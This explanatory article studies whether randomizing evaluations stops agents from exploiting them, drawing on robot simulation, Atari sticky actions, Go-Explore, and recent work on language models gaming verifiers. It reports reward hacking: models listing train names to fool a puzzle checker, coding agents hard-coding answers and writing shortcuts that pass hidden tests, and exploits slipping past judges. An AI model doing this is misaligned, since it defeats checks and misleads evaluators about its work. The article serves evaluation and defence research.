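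Exploits may remain even if a test finds none. If 435 independent runs contain no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an evaluator who keeps the best of 100 attempts would select an exploit about half the time, assuming exploits get the highest scores. Selecting the best attempt also reduces the benefit of a lower exploit rate. Under the same assumption, halving the rate from 10% to 5% lowers the chance that the best of 20 attempts is an exploit only from 88% to 64%.

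Auditors should count confirmed exploits, not just disagreements between the reported score and a trusted measurement. Atinafu and Cohen included control runs in which the agent changed nothing, and the two scores still differed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. Scores might therefore differ in 5% of episodes without any exploits.

### Robots that learned the simulator's mistakes

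Researchers in evolutionary robotics faced this problem in the 1990s. They evolved robot controllers in simulation by repeatedly copying the highest-scoring ones with small random changes. Some controllers came to rely on features that existed only in the simulator, and failed on real robots.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether noise would prevent this. They measured the noise in the sensors and motors of Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount, or twice that amount. They did five evolutionary runs at each noise level for each of two tasks. They scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot matched that behaviour.

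| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: behaviour | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: behaviour | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but the failures have clear causes. In simulation, one controller that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees at every wall and circled the arena forever. The real robot's turns varied slightly, and it ran into obstacles on one side because the controller ignored them.

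Doubling the noise in the simulator created a new exploit. One controller evolved to rely on the extra noise and failed on the real robot. It steered by two light sensors, and when the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too low to drive it forward. In the simulator, noise often pushed them over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

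Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, traced this failure to noise that was the same in every trial, which let controllers depend on it. The remedy was to vary every unreliable part of the simulation, including the noise level, from one trial to the next.

Jakobi tested this with a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Instead of modelling the junction properly, the simulator moved the robot from one straight corridor into another and made up the sensor readings for the missing part. These readings were high in some trials and low or random in others. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, so a controller that relied on the made-up readings scored badly.

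One evolved controller then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on a real robot. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Jakobi also warned that too much variation prevents any reliable controller from evolving. An evaluator of AI agents can copy the method by drawing a new noise level for each task from a range fixed in advance.

### Sticky actions in Atari games

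The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI agents play old Atari games. In the original version, each game always started in the same state and responded to the same moves in the same way. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of moves, without learning to react to the game.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a change. The researchers then introduced *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained the Brute and DQN, a neural network that learns to choose moves from the screen, with and without this noise.

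| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The noise cut the Brute's score by at least 87% in each of the three games, while DQN lost 11% in one and nothing in the others. As a result, DQN overtook the Brute in Asterix and Space Invaders.

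The type of noise mattered as much as the amount. Many researchers had made the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under this noise, because everything after the start remains predictable. Replacing some actions with random ones can hurt agents that don't use the exploit. In Q\*bert, for example, an agent loses a life if a single random action makes it jump off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can usually stop before it reaches the edge.

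The Brute was a weak opponent, however, because it had no good way to turn a memorized sequence into a skill. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that does. It first searches a fully predictable copy of the game, returning to promising positions and exploring from there. It then uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a neural network with sticky actions and random waits at the start of each game.

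In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires hundreds of precise moves between rewards, the final networks averaged 43,763 points under noise, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. Training succeeded 40% of the time with a single demonstration and in all five attempts with ten.

An AI agent could learn an exploit in the same two stages, first finding it in a clean copy of the evaluation and then practising until it works under noise. A thorough test should therefore include some training runs that start from a model that has already learned the exploit. If that model stops using the exploit, this is much stronger evidence that the noise has removed it than a new model's failure to find it.

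### Did known game bugs survive the noise?

The published results only partly show whether added noise removes an exploit. In the predictable phase, Go-Explore found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that keeps the player in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best sequence used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences before the noisy training, so their final scores are not evidence that noise would have stopped the agent from using the bug.

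*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bug in the same game. A player who touches a certain platform while carrying a key earns a reward, and can fetch a new key and repeat this forever. The researchers wrote a detector that ended any run in which the agent collected this reward.

The evidence is better for Q\*bert. A search algorithm found a bug that raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). *Back to Basics* (2018) reports that the same network scored low in 22 of 30 runs with different starting conditions. If the other eight runs each earned close to a million, the average was still about 260,000, more than ten times the old record, so the exploit was by far the best strategy even though it usually failed.

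Sticky actions should disrupt a precisely timed bug more than a changed start does. Suppose the bug yields a million points but requires a series of new moves, each at an exact moment, with no second chance. Each move has a 75% chance of happening on time. If the bug needs ten moves, it works 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) and averages 56,000 points, which is still more than the old record. If it needs 20, it averages about 3,200 points and is no longer worth trying.

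Some exploits need no precision. In the game Pitfall, losing a life puts the player back on the left side of the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that an agent entering from the right can therefore skip the hazards in between by dying. Noise that slightly delays the agent's moves would hardly affect this exploit.

*First return, then explore* (2020), which describes a later version of Go-Explore, tests every agent with sticky actions and random waits together, because each might cause difficulties that the other doesn't. Evaluators of AI agents can also combine kinds of noise when they aren't sure which kind disrupts an exploit.

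### Renaming the test items

For language models, a simple equivalent is to change details of a test that shouldn't matter. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the trains that go east, and a checker that tests only the trains in the puzzle accepts the list.

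Helff and colleagues rechecked each answer after renaming all the trains and cars. An answer that gives a real rule still works, but one that lists the old names fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used this shortcut 368 times and the larger GPT-5 only 4 times. Models that, as far as the researchers knew, had not been trained with RLVR never used it.

Models used the shortcut more often when they thought longer or had more RLVR training. GPT-5 mini used it 0 times when set to think briefly, 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest. OLMo 3 32B never used it, but OLMo 3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, used it 13 times. A test with a short training run or a low thinking limit could therefore miss an exploit that would appear with more training or thinking.

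They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. One earned its reward from the ordinary checker and the other from the check with new names. The first copy's scores on the two checks began to separate after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy's scores stayed almost equal. The difference is large, but the size of the gap is uncertain because they did only one training run per checker.

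This comes close to an experiment on randomized tests, but Helff and colleagues don't say that they drew new random names for every attempt. If the checker always turned "train0" into "t1", a model could in principle learn to list both names. Fresh random names would prevent this.

An evaluator could test whether the randomness itself helps by training three groups of agents. The first would face one fixed test suite, the second a suite drawn at random after each attempt, and the third every suite on every attempt. If the second and third groups exploit the tests equally rarely, the benefit comes from more varied tests, and the random draw only saves computing. The same design would work for judges or scoring rubrics.

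### Who does the auditing?

Few evaluators can have people read 870 programs closely, but hidden tests and a language model as a judge both take less work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these two methods on 154 hard programming problems. Agents could read and edit the tests in their working folder, while the researchers kept up to ten more tests per problem hidden.

The GPT-5 judge detected exploits better than the hidden tests did. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, it caught every exploit that the human reviewers confirmed and raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added little. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed the hidden tests without solving the whole problem. One of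 its shortcuts on the benchmark gave correct answers for small inputs and printed 0 for every large one.

This comparison rests on only 12 confirmed exploits, and people reviewed mainly the solutions that automatic methods had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger programs. Evaluators should therefore have people check a random sample of the work that the judge accepts. They should also keep the auditing judge out of the training reward, since Wong and colleagues saw models learn to get exploits past a judge that helped set the reward. Even then, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the noise to suit the same audited tasks will overfit to them, as developers can with a reused leaderboard.

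The choice of tasks also affects the result. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex wrote stored answers into its program in four of these nine, but in only 0.7% of the clear problems. An evaluation with only tasks that the agent can easily do honestly would miss most of this behaviour.

Impossible tasks can reduce the need for audits because no legitimate solution can pass them, so any pass must come from an exploit. NIST mentions researchers who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated on most of them. If the added noise flips verdicts at random, the evaluator has to use the unflipped verdict, or some failures will look like exploits.

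### Signs that the noise has failed

- The clean arm contains no exploits either. The agent was probably too weak, or trained for too short a time, to find them, so the test can't show whether the noise works.
- Exploits return after retraining, longer training or more thinking time. The noise has delayed the agent without removing its reason to exploit.
- The score and audited quality fall together. The noise is hurting honest work, and the exploit may still be the best option.
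- The score rises while audited quality stays the same or falls. The agent has probably found an exploit that tolerates the noise.
- The exploit usually fails but still has a higher average score than honest work, as in Q\*bert.
- A new exploit appears as the old one fades.
- The agent does worse when the evaluator removes the noise. It may have come to depend on the noise, like the robot that couldn't reach the lamp.
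- Exploits are rare in single attempts but common among the highest-scoring ones, and the evaluator keeps only the best.
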